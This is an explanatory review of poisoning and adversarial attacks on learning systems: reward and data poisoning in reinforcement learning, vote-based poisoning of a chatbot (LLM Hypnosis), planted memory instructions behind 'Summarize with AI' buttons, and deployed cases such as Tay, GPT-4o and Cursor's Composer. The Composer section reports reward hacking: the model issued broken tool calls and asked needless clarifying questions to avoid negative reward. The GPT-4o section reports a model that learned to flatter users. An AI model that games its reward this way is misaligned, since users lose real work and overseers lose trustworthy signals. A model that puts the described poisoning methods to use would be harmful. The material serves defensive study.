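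The average changes are small in some tasks, but the largest are not. Ordinary rewards in Hopper lie between 0 and 6, so a filter that rejected rewards outside the normal range would block a penalty of 20. The attacker could make smaller changes instead, but Xu and Singh found that very small ones sometimes had almost no effect.

They also tested what happens when the attacker runs out of budget. The agents usually kept to the target policy for a long time afterwards, because they rarely tried the actions that the attacker had penalised. A rival attack that also rewarded the target action used up its budget early, so the agents recovered sooner.

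### Tasks that resist cheap attacks

How much an attacker must tamper with rewards also depends on the task. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, call a task attackable if the total tampering needed to enforce a target policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average tampering per episode then shrinks towards zero.

The theory covers linear tasks, in which rewards and the chances of reaching each next state are linear functions of a set of features. This links the agent's estimates for different actions. Suppose an agent chooses between doses of 0, 5 and 10 milligrams and models the benefit as a straight line. By changing the rewards, an attacker can tilt the line so that 0 or 10 looks best, but no straight line peaks at 5, so the attacker cannot teach the agent to prefer the middle dose. This limit would be a serious fault if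 5 really were the best dose, because the agent could not learn that either.

To test a task, the researchers leave the reward for the target actions unchanged and search for changes to the other rewards that give the target the largest advantage. If this advantage is positive, an attack can succeed with a budget that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Otherwise, any successful attack needs a budget that grows at least in proportion to the number of episodes. The method also reproduces Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold as a special case.

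Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks, using networks that learned approximately linear features. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted success, and failed in 88% to 95% of those where it predicted failure. The same task could be vulnerable with one set of learned features and robust with another. The guarantee therefore applies only to the agent's linear model of the task, and only to the target policy that the developers tested.

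### Poisoned recordings that pass testing

An attacker may poison the data an agent learns from before deployment, without touching the rewards it receives afterward. Many agents first learn from recorded data, which developers may collect from the public or buy from other companies. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage* (2025) reports that poisoning 1% of such a dataset can reduce an agent's performance by 90%. Developers would probably notice such a large drop before deploying the agent.

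Yu, Kang and Zhang, in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL* (2024), designed an attack that causes damage later. Cautious training normally keeps the critic's value estimates low for actions that the recordings don't cover. The attack alters some recorded rewards so that the critic overestimates all actions by a similar amount. The ranking of the actions hardly changes, so the agent behaves normally in tests.

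Errors in a poisoned critic can be harmless while the policy is frozen but lower the agent's return once it learns online, even if the rewards it learns from are accurate. Suppose a familiar action is worth 10 and an unfamiliar one is worth 3, but the poisoned critic values them at 18 and 15. The agent takes the familiar action and, after enough accurate rewards, lowers its estimate for that action from 18 to 10. The unfamiliar action, still valued at 15, now looks better, so the agent switches to it and its return falls.

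Yu and colleagues tested the attack on agents that first learned from recordings and then continued online. They altered the rewards of 2% of the recorded steps in two walking tasks, Walker2d and Hopper. During online learning, the return fell from 3,800 to 2,500 in Walker2d and from 3,000 to 2,600 in Hopper. The attacker designed the changes by training a substitute agent on the same data, so it did not need access to the real one. With that access, it could reduce the return in Hopper to 2,000. The agents eventually recover because the rewards they receive online are unaltered, but users of a deployed agent would have to put up with the drop in the meantime.

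The effect of such an attack is hard to distinguish from the drop in performance that often occurs anyway when training moves online. Developers could check for an attack by letting the agent act without updating it and comparing the critic's predictions with the actual returns. In the invented example, a prediction of 18 for an action that keeps earning 10 would reveal the attack. Yu and colleagues leave defences to future work.

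*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* takes a more general approach based on differential privacy, which limits how much a small number of records can affect what a program learns, usually by adding random noise. The defence provides guarantees about the agent's actions and expected return after offline training. Yu and colleagues' attack leaves both almost unchanged at that point, so the guarantees would need to cover the online stage too to protect against it.

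### One poisoned task in a sequence

When an agent learns tasks one after another, bad data from one task can damage what it knows about the others. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image classification. The attacker controls the data for a single task and knows nothing about the network or the other tasks.

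In one version, the attacker applies the same visible distortion, such as blur, to every image in half of the task's classes. The network can then tell the classes apart by the distortion, so it learns less about the objects. The researchers divided ten classes of images into five tasks and poisoned the third. They compared a network that learned the tasks in sequence, using a method meant to reduce forgetting, with one that learned all ten classes together. The table shows final accuracy without and with poisoning.

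| Classes tested | Learned together | Learned in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks before the poisoned one | 93.4% → 93.8% | 62.3% → 43.8% |
| Poisoned task | 93.6% → 46.2% | 50.2% → 41.9% |
| Tasks after it | 92.4% → 92.7% | 63.9% → 50.2% |
| All classes | 93.1% → 83.8% | 60.5% → 46.0% |

When the network learned all the tasks together, training on the clean classes kept the shared weights useful for those classes, and the damage stayed within the poisoned task. When it learned the tasks in sequence, it trained only on poisoned data during the third task, which overwrote old skills and left it with a worse starting point for new ones.

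In a test with 100 classes, Pawlak and colleagues made the anti-forgetting penalty, which holds the network closer to its old behaviour, ten times stronger. The attack then did less damage to later tasks but more to earlier ones. Replaying clean examples from old tasks weakened the attack, much as replay protected Tseng and colleagues' Go agent from forgetting. But an attacker may have poisoned the stored examples too.

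The attack is limited by its need to corrupt most of the data in its chosen classes. In the 100-class test, altering 80% of the images in those classes did much less damage than altering all of them. Filters that look for a few unusual examples are poorly suited to this attack because most of the batch may be bad. Holding out some of the new data for testing doesn't help either, because the attacker has poisoned that data too.

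The researchers' own defence saves a checkpoint before each task and restores it if training changes the network's internal activity too much. It caught 80% of attacks that distorted every class and 60% of those that distorted half. It classified 92.3% of all tasks correctly under the first attack and 86.2% under the second, but only 8% of the tasks were poisoned, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have classified 92% correctly. These figures imply that about half the alarms were false for the first attack and about 70% for the second.

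None of these experiments involved an agent that acts. However, the cyber defenders in the previous section also lost old skills when they trained on one attacker at a time. The same mechanism could plausibly affect reinforcement learning, though the size of the effect may differ.

### Poisoning a little at a time

A filter that catches sudden changes may miss slow ones. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed this for programs that detect unusual traffic on computer networks. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and are retrained regularly as it changes. In a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little extra traffic at first and more in each later period. With each retraining, the detector learns to treat some of the extra traffic as normal, until it can no longer detect the large attack planned from the start.

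Suppose a detector rejects any week in which traffic is more than 20% above the previous week's. It would reject a sudden fourfold increase, but an attacker who raises traffic by 15% a week would pass every check and reach about four times the original level after ten weeks (1.15^10 ≈ 4.05).

This works because the detector compares new data only with earlier data, which the attacker has already shifted. Zhang and colleagues' agent differs because every altered reward still includes the true reward, which keeps pulling the agent's estimates back toward the correct values. Changes that stay below the lower threshold fail however long the attack lasts.

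Developers can compare new data with an old, trusted sample as well as with last week's data, but this will also raise alarms when legitimate traffic grows. *ANTIDOTE* instead proposes a detector based on robust statistics, which are less sensitive to extreme values. This makes poisoning harder without tying the detector to a permanent baseline.

### What one user's votes can do

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can steer a chatbot trained on users' votes, despite two limits that give companies reason to think the risk is small. The attacker is one of many users, and users can only vote on the model's responses, not write them.

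In this attack, one user writes a prompt that makes the model about equally likely to give a false answer or a harmless one, then votes for the false answer when it appears. The balance matters because a vote can't reinforce an answer the model never gives, and has little effect on one it always gives. After the company trains the model on these votes, it becomes more likely to prefer the false answer even when other users ask an ordinary question.

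To test this, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, with KTO, which makes upvoted responses more likely and downvoted ones less likely. They measured how often the model gave the false answer a higher probability than a correct one.

| What the attacker taught | Poisoned examples | Other examples | False or unsafe answer preferred, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal or object | 200 | 1,800 | 5% → 51% |
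| Same, with an ordinary question added to the prompt | 200 | 1,800 | 5% → 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% → 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% → 73% |
| Insecure computer code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% → 53% |

For the news stories, as few as 250 poisoned examples had a large effect. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of the experiments, so a company that checked only such scores would miss the attack.

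Adding thousands of ordinary examples weakened the poisoning attack surprisingly little. The examples covered unrelated subjects, so none contradicted the false news. The model had also trained on them before, so it probably had little left to learn from them. Honest votes on the same stories might have countered the attack better.

The experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how well it would work on a commercial chatbot. Hilel and colleagues did not test any company's production system, and they note that providers may already filter out such votes. The experiments covered one model, two invented names, four news stories and one coding flaw. The test also compared the probabilities of prepared answers, so a preference for the false one doesn't mean the model would produce it on its own in conversation. A 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis* found that the effect also occurs with DPO,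 another common training method.

### Filtering feedback and limiting each user

Each vote in this attack looks legitimate because a real user is rating a real response. A filter could discard conversations in which the prompt lists answers for the model to choose from. This would stop the version Hilel and colleagues tested, but an attacker may find a less obvious prompt with the same effect.

Cursor could cap each user's influence without having to recognise the prompt. In the earlier example of a rare programming language, where saboteurs provided two thirds of Tab's feedback, suppose three saboteurs rejected 200 suggestions between them, while 20 honest programmers rated five each and accepted 70% of those. The measured acceptance rate is again 23%, or 70 out of 300, which is too low for Tab to show the suggestions. If Cursor counted at most five responses per person, the saboteurs would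 contribute only 15 rejections. The rate would be 61%, or 70 out of 115, and Tab would keep showing the suggestions.

But the saboteurs could restore the original result by opening 40 accounts. An attacker who needs 250 votes to spread a false news story would need 50 accounts under a cap of five votes per account. A cap therefore works only as well as the company can stop one person from opening many accounts. It also discards honest feedback from heavy users.

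Even a capped attacker faces no opposition on subjects where nobody else votes. A company could wait to train on a subject until enough independent users have given feedback on it. This would make the attack harder, but it would also delay learning about rare languages and recent events, where a model trained on older data may need feedback most.

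## What has happened to deployed systems that learn from their users?

Several companies have let systems learn from the public, and some of those systems got worse. In the two cases described most fully by their developers, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer, the developers report no attacker. The reward favoured behaviour they didn't want, and people had to notice and step in. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. The most famous case, Microsoft's Tay, may have involved little learning, and the most encouraging recent result comes from a simulation.

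| System | What changed | How quickly | Learning signal | Who pushed against it | What stopped the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (2016) | Unclear | Trouble within hours | Users' messages | Organised trolls | Microsoft took it offline |
| GPT-4o (April 2025) | Weights | One batch update | Several rewards, including users' votes | No known attacker | OpenAI restored an earlier version |
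| Composer (2026) | Weights | About every five hours | Users' responses to its work | No known attacker | Engineers changed the reward |
| Tencent Cloud's code completion (2026) | Weights | Training on collected logs | The code users ended up with | No known attacker | No decline reported |
| Banking agent, experiment (2026) | Written notes | After each conversation | Verdicts or corrections | Nobody | No overall decline |
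| CLaaS, experiment (2026) | A small add-on to the weights | During use | An automatic checker | A simulated adaptive attacker | A limit on the age of training data |

### Tay: learning or repetition?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours and more than 95,000 tweets.

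Microsoft linked Tay's behaviour to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate" (quoted in Ingram, 2016). BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* likewise attributes the behaviour to hate speech that Tay absorbed from users, although Microsoft sources said that Tay had some filters for vulgar language.

But Tay also had a "repeat after me" function, which posted whatever a user typed after that phrase and required no learning. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) examined tens of thousands of tweets and found that the objectionable ones were almost always dictated. It also reports that Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who reverse-engineered the bot, concluded that Tay used a library of hand-written conversation rules and that Microsoft had failed to remove the rule for repeating users.

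Some offensive replies did not follow this pattern. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) treats this as language Tay had picked up from trolls. However, Microsoft had trained Tay on public data before the release, so the reply could have come from that data. To find out which, someone would have to compare Tay's answers to the same question before and after the trolls arrived, and none of these accounts does.

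Dictation therefore explains most of the offensive tweets that people examined, and learning may explain some of the rest. But a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, hosted by Hack Liberty, lists Tay as a case of poisoning because the bot used its conversations as training data. Nobody has shown that Tay was a reinforcement learning system. None of these accounts describes a reward, and a program can copy phrases without one.

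Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argue in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* that any software that changes in response to the public has this kind of weakness, so its developers should expect abuse. They add that if Microsoft's staff had monitored Tay closely enough to keep offensive tweets from the public, the trolls wouldn't have known whether their attack was working. Such monitoring would have helped whether Tay was repeating dictated text or had learned to write offensive tweets. But Tay was posting nearly 100 tweets a minute, so checking each one would have taken a large team.

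### How users' approval made GPT-4o flatter them

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Unlike Tay's makers, OpenAI published a detailed account of how this happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The model writes responses to prompts, the signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This signal and the other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together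 they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A modest change in how much user approval counts toward the reward can reverse what a model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher reward if approval makes up 35% of the total (0.73 versus 0.705), but the flattering answer does if approval makes up 45% (0.735 versus 0.71).

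Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally gave good results, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A small number of users also tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the experts' impressions and released the update.

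The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such trials partly by the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If users vote for flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in both training and testing. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on the company's forum, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A vote on one answer can't show how the user will feel about the advice a month later.

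OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could do this because it had saved a version that already worked, but users had the sycophantic model for several days.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the user trial looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and planned an early trial that users could join to give direct feedback.

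GPT-4o got worse after a batch update, and OpenAI mentioned no attacker in its account. Ordinary users changed the model by voting for answers they liked. Hilel and colleagues showed on a small model that a single user can also exploit votes deliberately.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor releases updates much more often. Each round of Composer's training uses billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. It needs this much data because the feedback is noisy. Jackson and colleagues say they keep the cycle to about five hours so that the data comes from the model being trained, or nearly the same one. Training on an older model's data would be harder, and would make the new model more likely to take a behaviour past the point where it helps.

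The tests before each release include CursorBench, Cursor's own coding benchmark. Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users:

| Measure | Change after real-time training |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Users sending a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

All three changes are in the right direction, but the first two are small, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. An edit may also stay in the code because the user hasn't noticed what is wrong with it. The figures are good evidence that users were a little happier with the model and weaker evidence that its code was better.

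### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to exploit two flaws in its reward. The model issues tool calls, which are commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to issue a broken call when it was likely to fail a task, which let it avoid a negative reward.

Cursor threw away the examples with broken calls, so the model probably learned to make such calls from the examples that Cursor kept. Honest attempts at very hard tasks usually failed, so training made them less likely. Because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, the others became more likely, including broken calls, and no penalty pushed those back down. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples.

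In the second exploit, described earlier, Composer asked clarifying questions to put off risky edits. Asking is often right, so Cursor couldn't simply penalise it. Jackson and colleagues explain that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, however rarely the model made them. They changed the reward until the share of interactions with edits stabilised, but didn't publish the new formula.

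In both exploits, the model earned more reward by avoiding a task than by trying it and failing. Cursor Tab's simplified reward also favours showing nothing over showing a suggestion that users will probably reject. That is sensible for Tab, which makes unrequested suggestions and should often show nothing. Composer's users have asked for something, so its reward has to count avoiding the work as a failure.

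### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but also makes it more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users want their problems solved and will object if the model cheats, which alerts developers to each exploit.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says that the model can sometimes detect when it is in an artificial environment and then tries tricks to raise its reward. Training on real work removes that difference between training and use.

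Cursor's own examples support the claim less well. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call were presumably dissatisfied, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the model never learned from their dissatisfaction. Cursor caught the shift towards clarifying questions through its own monitoring. In each case, training on users' responses produced the exploit, and engineers had to correct it.

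Users may also reward the wrong behaviour. GitHub originally trained its coding assistant, Copilot, to get as many of its suggestions accepted as possible. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, this risked favouring many short, simple suggestions, which are easy to accept but save little work. Users told GitHub that this wasn't what they needed, and it began to measure how much of the suggested text they kept as well, but only because it paid attention to more than its acceptance rate.

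Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for failures that users notice, dislike and report in a form that the reward includes. It is weak for flattery, which people may enjoy, and for security flaws they don't see. Jackson and colleagues make their claim conditional on a reward that truly captures what users want, and both of their exploits arose because the reward failed to do this.

### What Cursor leaves out

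Jackson and colleagues discuss how a model might exploit its reward, but not how users might. They don't mention limits on each account's influence or checks for coordinated feedback.

Large batches give some protection. Suppose a round uses two billion tokens and an average interaction takes 20,000. The batch then contains 100,000 interactions, and an attacker who wants to supply 1% of them needs 1,000 every five hours. But a large batch does little to protect a rare programming language, as in the earlier Tab example. CursorBench would probably catch a general decline in coding ability, but it could easily miss damage confined to one language.

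The short cycle lets Cursor replace a bad checkpoint within hours, but it also lets an attacker see the effect of an attempt and adjust the next one up to four or five times a day. Cursor is also considering versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each person would have more influence over these models, but an organisation usually knows who its users are and can remove one who causes trouble.

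Cursor also expects Composer to take on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours instead of responding within an hour. Their judgements should be clearer because they will be assessing finished work, but there will be fewer judgements, so each false one would matter more.

### Learning from what users write instead

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains Tencent Cloud's code completion model on the code that users end up with, whether they accept the model's suggestion, change it or write their own. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the text immediately before and after the cursor. It waits until the user edits another file or changes that surrounding text, then treats whatever code is now between the two recorded passages as the right answer. A language model trims that code to the part the user needed at that moment.

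A correction gives the model more information than a rejection does, because it shows what the user wanted instead. The model learns from these corrections through supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, so it has no reward to exploit. In live use, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Some of that increase may come from shorter suggestions, since Dong and colleagues trim the training examples so that users can check the suggestions in seconds. Shorter suggestions can inflate an acceptance rate, as happened at GitHub.

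Dong and colleagues assume that users are responsible for their code and will correct it. A saboteur could write insecure code, open another file so that the system records it, and then delete it. Tencent's training data came from developers at Tencent Cloud, and the improvement carried over to outside users. Learning from a known group while serving a wider one is a simple way to limit who can influence a model, as long as the two groups have similar needs.

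### Agents that learn by taking notes

Developers can also keep an agent's weights fixed and let it write notes for later use. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), an agent attempted each of 97 simulated banking tasks four times. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and could write a short rule about what to do in a given situation. It could search these rules in later conversations.

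With no memory, the open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded, and to 17.0% when it also saw the correct actions after each failure. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%. The agents faced the same tasks repeatedly, so the experiment shows that notes help with recurring problems but does not show whether they help with new kinds of problem.

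The notes also did little damage to existing skills. Of the 13 tasks that Mistral Large could already solve at least once, it still solved 10 with corrections and 11 with verdicts alone, a loss that could be due to chance. But the gains were unreliable. When the agent solved a task with corrections, it had only a 65% chance of solving it again on the next attempt.

Several restrictions protect the memory:

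- The agent can save notes only after a conversation has ended, so it can't store a confident mistake halfway through.
- If it fails and sees only the verdict, it may record what to avoid but not what to do instead.
- It may not contradict or weaken a rule based on a verified correction. If its experience conflicts with one, it has to save a separate note about the conflict.

The last restriction could backfire under attack. If someone supplied a false correction, the agent would store it as a verified rule and protect it from later evidence. The experiment couldn't show this because its feedback was always accurate. Tablan and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the memory system, leave unreliable feedback to other features of the product, which they didn't test here.

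Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with notes written by Claude Sonnet 5, a higher rate than with its own notes. But a false note in a shared memory could spread damage to other models just as easily.

People are already trying to plant such notes. Microsoft found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button gives the user's AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count doesn't show how many of these attempts worked. A planted note is easier to remove than a change to a model's weights, because a person can read and delete it.

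### Training while an attacker adapts

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could improve by changing its weights while an attacker was also adapting. The agent, a small language model (Qwen3-8B), had to follow a set of rules in each of 100 scenarios while another language model tried to make it break a rule. The attacker had up to three attempts per scenario and was told after each whether it had succeeded. The untrained agent resisted 54.3% of attacks when the attacker had one attempt, 27.2% when it had three and 16.1% when it had five.

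The system trains a small set of additional weights in the background and loads them into the running agent. It stores recent conversations and uses each for several updates, because a single deployment produces much less data than Cursor's does. The researchers divided the scenarios into five groups, presented them to the agent in order, and saved a checkpoint after each group.

| Method | Success on groups not yet met | Forgetting, in percentage points | Final success on all groups |
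|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Past attacks and feedback in the prompt | 28.3% | 8.9 | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 | 75.2% |

REINFORCE++ and PPO train the agent mainly on whether it kept to its rules. In self-distillation, a slowly changing copy of the agent receives written feedback on the agent's answer, and the agent learns to respond as the copy would with that feedback. This gives the agent guidance on the whole answer rather than only a pass or fail.

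Putting past attacks in the prompt didn't help, although notes had helped the banking agents. Those agents faced the same tasks again, and their notes were rules distilled from experience. Here, each scenario combined rules in a new way, and the prompt contained the past attacks themselves.

Learning could also collapse without corrupted data. With REINFORCE++, final success was 31.2% when the system discarded conversations after one update and 43.9% when it kept them for up to 25 updates. When it kept them for up to 50, training collapsed because the conversations came from a policy too different from the current one. Self-distillation still worked at 50. Too high a learning rate could also ruin the agent within one or two groups. The researchers chose these settings by trying several and comparing the results, which a company can't safely do on its users.

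Of these cases, CLaaS is the clearest evidence that learning during deployment can help against an adaptive adversary. But Fallah and colleagues measured forgetting only on the same 100 scenarios, so the agent may have lost other skills. The attacker could send messages but couldn't tamper with the reward, which came from a program that checked each answer against the rules. This works only for rules a program can check, such as the format of an answer. Composer's developers have no such program to check whether an edit is what the user wanted, so they have to ask the users, and some users may lie.

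## What can be proved about learning against an adversary?

An experiment such as CLaaS tests a learning agent only against attackers its designers thought of, whereas a proof covers every attacker that fits its assumptions. The best-known proofs limit an agent's regret under any sequence of attacks. But an agent can have no regret and still lose heavily, because regret doesn't account for how the adversary would have behaved if the agent had acted differently. Proofs that account for those reactions assume that the adversary forgets or reacts predictably, which may not hold for a malicious one.

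### What regret measures

Suppose the agent plays policy π_t in episode t and faces attack ν_t. With J(π, ν) again standing for expected return, the agent's regret after T episodes is:

regret = (the maximum over π of the sum of J(π, ν_t)) − (the sum of J(π_t, ν_t))

For example, if an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 60 times and scissors 40 times, a player who always chose rock would win 40 rounds and draw the rest. An agent that won as many rounds as it lost therefore has a regret of 40, or 0.4 per round. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero, and the agent eventually does about as well as the best single policy in the comparison.

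### EXP3 step by step

The method that Liu and colleagues use to reweight their prepared policies is called EXP3. It suits agents that see only the result of the option they chose. With five policies, and returns scaled to run from 0 to 1, it works like this:

1. The agent gives each policy a probability of 0.2.
2. It draws a policy, say the third, and follows it for a whole episode. Suppose the return is 0.6.
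3. It divides the return by the probability of the draw. The third policy gets a credit of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, and the others get 0.
4. It adds each credit to that policy's running total and makes each probability proportional to e^(η × total), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.02, the third policy's probability rises to 21.0% and the others fall to 19.8%.
5. It draws again using the new probabilities.

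The division makes the credits accurate on average. The third policy gets a credit of 3 with probability 1/5 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.6, its actual return. The random draw also matters, because an adversary that knew which policy was coming could prepare the attack that hurts that policy most.

With K policies, the expected regret is at most (log K)/η + ηKT, using natural logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning slowly, and the second is the cost of reacting to chance results. The best compromise is η = √(log K / (KT)), which is 0.02 for five policies and 800 episodes. If the maximum return is H, this gives:

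average regret per episode ≤ 2H√(K log K / T)

With K = 5 policies, the bound is about 0.20H at T = 800 episodes and 0.02H at T = 80,000. With 50 policies, it would be 0.99H at 800 episodes, which guarantees almost nothing.

The bound limits the agent's total loss over all episodes. Unlike the certificates that an agent can calculate in small games, it doesn't limit the loss in any single episode. For example, an average loss of 0.02H over 80,000 episodes would allow about 1,600 episodes in which the agent earned nothing while the best policy earned the maximum.

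### Why the agent needs a short list of policies

An agent would ideally have low regret compared with every possible policy, but Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this efficiently. A regret bound that grows more slowly than T can't also be polynomial in the number of states, actions and steps per episode.

The proof uses an attacker that shows the agent the same meaningless observation at every step. Suppose each episode has 20 steps with two possible actions at each, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. The agent gets no hints, so it has to search about a million sequences. It could find the right one eventually, but the number of sequences doubles with every extra step.

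The result holds even if the attacker has only one false observation available for each state. However, it relies on the attacker being able to make the agent mistake one state for another with very different rewards and consequences. It may not apply to a robot whose sensor readings an attacker can shift only slightly, if nearby states have similar rewards and consequences. Liu and colleagues leave that case open.

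A short list avoids the search but may lack a good answer to some attack. The researchers define the gap as the largest difference, over all attacks, between the best possible policy's return and that of the best policy on the list:

average regret against all policies ≤ 2H√(K log K / T) + gap

More episodes shrink the first term but leave the gap unchanged. If the gap is 0.1H, the bound is 0.12H after 80,000 episodes and never falls below 0.1H. Adding policies may reduce the gap, but it also increases K.

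To build the list, Liu and colleagues train each new policy together with an attack, looking for the pair in which the new policy improves most on the existing list, so the attack need not be the most damaging one. In theory, stopping when the largest remaining improvement is small limits the gap. But they train neural networks by gradient steps, which may miss a larger improvement, so the gap for their robots is unknown.

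Some tasks also need very long lists. In one constructed task with two states and two actions, any list of fewer than 2^H policies leaves a gap of at least 0.25. The maximum return in that task is H, so the gap is a small share of it when episodes are long.

### Five policies on four robots

Liu and colleagues tested lists of five policies on four simulated walking robots. They compared these lists with three methods that each train a single policy to withstand the worst attack. They also ran EXP3 on a list of those three single policies. The table shows average returns.

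| Robot | No attack: five policies | No attack: best single policy | Strongest attack: five policies | Strongest attack: best single policy | Strongest attack: EXP3 with the three single policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 | 3,616 | 2,896 | 2,579 | 2,627 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 | 4,178 | 5,803 | 2,722 | 3,158 |
| Halfcheetah | 7,095 | 6,289 | 4,411 | 4,269 | 4,328 |
| Ant | 5,769 | 5,596 | 4,312 | 3,164 | 3,246 |

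On Ant, the new list of policies scored 36% higher than the best single policy under the strongest attack. The differences on Hopper and Halfcheetah were smaller than the spread between episodes. Most of the improvement on Ant came from having better policies to choose from, since adapting with EXP3 raised the older methods' score only from 3,164 to 3,246.

Part of the lead also came from more reliable training. The scores in the table come from the median of 21 trained agents. When Liu and colleagues compared the best agents, their method's lead on Ant shrank to 4,406 versus 4,273, and on Hopper an older method scored higher, with 3,284 versus 3,057. They suggest that the older methods often get stuck on a mediocre policy, while theirs keeps searching for policies that behave differently.

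Training took roughly twice as long as it did for the older methods. During deployment, the agent usually identified the best policy for an unchanging attack within 800 episodes. Lists of three policies were enough to beat the older methods.

The agent also earned more on average when the attack on Ant came and went. In one test, the attacker switched between the strongest attack and none at regular intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes. In another, it had a set probability of switching every 50 episodes. Both attackers followed preset schedules, so they were fixed adversaries. EXP3's regret bound also covers an attacker that studies the agent's past choices before each episode, but the experiments didn't include one.

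### How an agent can lose heavily without regret

Even a perfect regret score may be a poor measure of how well an agent does against an adversary that reacts to its choices. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) describes an adversary that picks an option the agent has some chance of choosing first. If the agent chooses it first, the agent takes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, it takes no loss in any later round.

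An agent that uses EXP3 with five options has a one-in-five chance of making the fatal choice. Over 80,000 rounds, its average loss is about 16,000. Its regret is exactly 0, because after the first choice every option gives the same loss. Regret compares the agent's loss with what different choices would have lost if the adversary had still reacted to the agent's real ones.

Policy regret instead compares what the agent earned with what it would have earned by playing one policy from the start, with the adversary reacting to that policy. In this example, policy regret is about 16,000. Every learning algorithm has some option that it might choose first, so for any algorithm there is an adversary that makes this choice an irreversible mistake. Policy regret then grows in proportion to T, however much the algorithm learns afterwards.

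An adversary can exploit EXP3 without lastingly punishing a past choice. Arora and colleagues describe one that calculates EXP3's current probabilities and sets each option's loss equal to its probability. Whichever option EXP3 favours then has the highest loss, so EXP3 drifts towards choosing evenly and, with five options, keeps losing about 0.2 a round. A player who stuck to one option would have lost far less, because the adversary would have kept calculating a lower probability for that option and so giving it a lower loss.

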